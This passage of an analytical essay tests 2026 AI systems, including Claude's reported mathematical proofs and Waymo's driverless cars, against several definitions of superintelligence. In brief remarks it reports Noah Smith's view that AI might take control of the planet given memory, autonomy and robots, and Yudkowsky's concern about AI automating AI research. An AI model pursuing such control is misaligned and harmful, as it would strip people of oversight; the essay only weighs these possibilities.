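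This assumes that problems have roughly the same order of difficulty for machines as for people, which often isn't true. A calculator can easily multiply two 20-digit numbers, which is hard for a person, but for decades no computer could recognise a cat as any child can. Forecasting is a better test of Wang's claim. Predicting an election surely takes less brilliance than proving the Riemann hypothesis, yet by the summer AI systems had only matched the best human forecasters. Either people already forecast nearly as well as possible, or ability in mathematics doesn't carry over as well as Wang expects.

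Writing may be another weakness. Alpöge said that when he asked Claude to put the proof into words, it produced more than 250,000 unreadable pages. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that he later called this a joke, though he may not have meant that seriously. Either way, Claude's paper on Valiant's conjecture came out days later at 70 pages, and Globes calls it persuasive, so this weakness may not last.

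Even if Wang is right about what is missing, a system without know-how still can't do the work. A brilliant student on the first day of medical school has all the intelligence a surgeon needs but doesn't yet know how to operate.

In remarks in The Week that predate the Riemann proof, Nick Bostrom compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A model gets most of its knowledge from training. It can keep notes and read them later, but it doesn't get steadily better at a job as an employee does. This limitation mattered little for the October problems, which took a few hours each and needed no knowledge of a particular workplace. It matters much more for running a hospital, where a good manager has spent years learning which procedures staff ignore.

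Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, called AI superintelligent even before the autumn's proofs. He argues that computers already had superhuman speed and memory, and that language models added what they lacked, a roughly human ability to handle words and ideas, so AI can now read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once. Smith accepts that this intelligence is "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others, but says human intelligence is jagged too.

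Smith is right that no person can do these things. But under the usual definitions, a superintelligence has to be far ahead of people at virtually everything, and a machine doesn't meet that standard just because people's abilities are uneven too. Smith is mainly interested in whether AI could take control of the planet. He thinks it might already be able to if it also had lasting memory, full autonomy, capable robots and control of its own supply chain. A system could conceivably take control without being better than people at choosing films, so his standard is reasonable for his purpose, but it differs from the usual definitions.

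Smith also suspects that people may be close to the theoretical maximum in judgement and intuition. If so, no system could far surpass them in either. Yudkowsky's definition accepts optimal performance, so a system would then only need to match people at judgement to meet it.

### Driving

Yann LeCun replied sarcastically to Musk in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduces. He asked why, if superintelligence has arrived, no car can yet drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could ("level-5" autonomy), when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and that the comparison with cats is even worse.

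Some readers replied that superhuman self-driving cars are already carrying passengers. The company Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

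That is a large advantage, and probably the figure that matters most to passengers. But it comes from Waymo's own analysis, which compares the cars with ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The definitions of superintelligence require a system to beat the best people, and a sober, careful driver with 20 years of experience is much safer than average.

On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. Most learner drivers would understand that a row of police cars across the road means stop. The suspension is compatible with the crash figures, because a car can be safer than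 human drivers on ordinary streets and still handle an unusual situation worse than a teenager would.

LeCun's comparison of learning speeds holds up better. One reader objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Even if all of that person's waking hours count as practice, they total about 100,000. Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles, which at 30 miles an hour takes nine million hours, about 90 times as long. But definitions of superintelligence depend on how well a system performs, not on how much practice it needed. Slow learning is a serious handicap mainly where there is little to practise on, as with a new disease or an unexpected road closure.

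Driving also shows how much depends on what counts as one system, because the software that drives Waymo's cars is separate from Claude and can't prove theorems. It is also unclear whether robots belong in the argument, because the definitions concern cognitive tasks. A machine that can't fold a shirt because it lacks good hands has a mechanical problem, while one that can't plan how to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen has a cognitive problem. The eight-year-old in LeCun's example is better than the machines at both tasks.

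### Work that a computer can mark

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The record of 2026 fits this pattern. A plausible reason is that a developer can let a model try a million proofs, have a computer check each one, and train the model to do more of what worked, but nobody can do that with a million school reforms.

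Yudkowsky divides checkable from open-ended work in about the same place but is much more alarmed. In his reaction to the Riemann proof, which thezvi quotes, he says the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and he thinks this includes research on improving AI. If he is right, AI that is good at checkable work could find better ways to train AI for open-ended work, and the gap might close. But part of AI research may be open-ended too. Even when a computer can confirm that a model's test score went up, it can't check whether the test measured anything worth having.

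The natural sciences fall in between. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) trying and failing to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity. People haven't produced an accepted one either, so the failure doesn't show that AI is behind them. But Defector is right that we need experiments to decide between rival theories that are equally consistent.

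### The record against each definition

| Definition | Do existing systems meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow superhuman system | Yes | Stockfish at chess, and the newest models at solving open problems in mathematics |
| Noahpinion: jagged superintelligence | Yes | Superhuman speed, memory and range of knowledge, with roughly human language ability |
| AI Impacts: a set of systems that together match people at virtually everything and beat them at some things | Disputed | The second half is true, but driving in unusual conditions and household work count against the first |
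| Good: better than the best person at every intellectual activity | No | AI is only level with the best forecasters |
| Bostrom (1998): much smarter than the best people in practically every field | No | Nobody has shown this for general wisdom or social skills, and current models don't keep learning |
| Speed form: what a human mind does, but much faster | Disputed | True of much reading, coding and mathematics, but not of everything a mind does |
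| Quality form: intellectual work that people in practice cannot do | Disputed, and only for mathematics | Nobody knows what people would have proved without AI |
| Genewein and colleagues: better than tens of thousands of experts at virtually all tasks | No | Far short on breadth, and uncertain even in mathematics |

The quality form of superintelligence is the hardest to judge. Shashua's remark that no person would have thought of Claude's methods supports the claim that existing systems have reached it. But people can apparently follow such work once they have it, whereas a dog can't understand even a short proof. The Lean code for the Riemann proof soon shrank from 17 million lines to 300,000, which someone could read in about 100 working days at ten seconds a line, and leading mathematicians are starting to understand the argument.

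The Riemann hypothesis is a weaker test of DeepMind's threshold than mathematicians' 167 years of failure to prove it would suggest. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, far less than the year that the threshold allows, but the human effort was also far less than in DeepMind's example, which has 20,000 well-organised experts working for ten years, or 200,000 person-years. If 1,000 mathematicians at a time had given a tenth of their working hours to the problem since 1859, that would come to 16,700 person-years, about 8 percent of that total. Most of the mathematicians who tried also worked alone or in small groups, and many died before there were computers. No effort on the scale of DeepMind's example was ever made, and none will be now that there is a proof.
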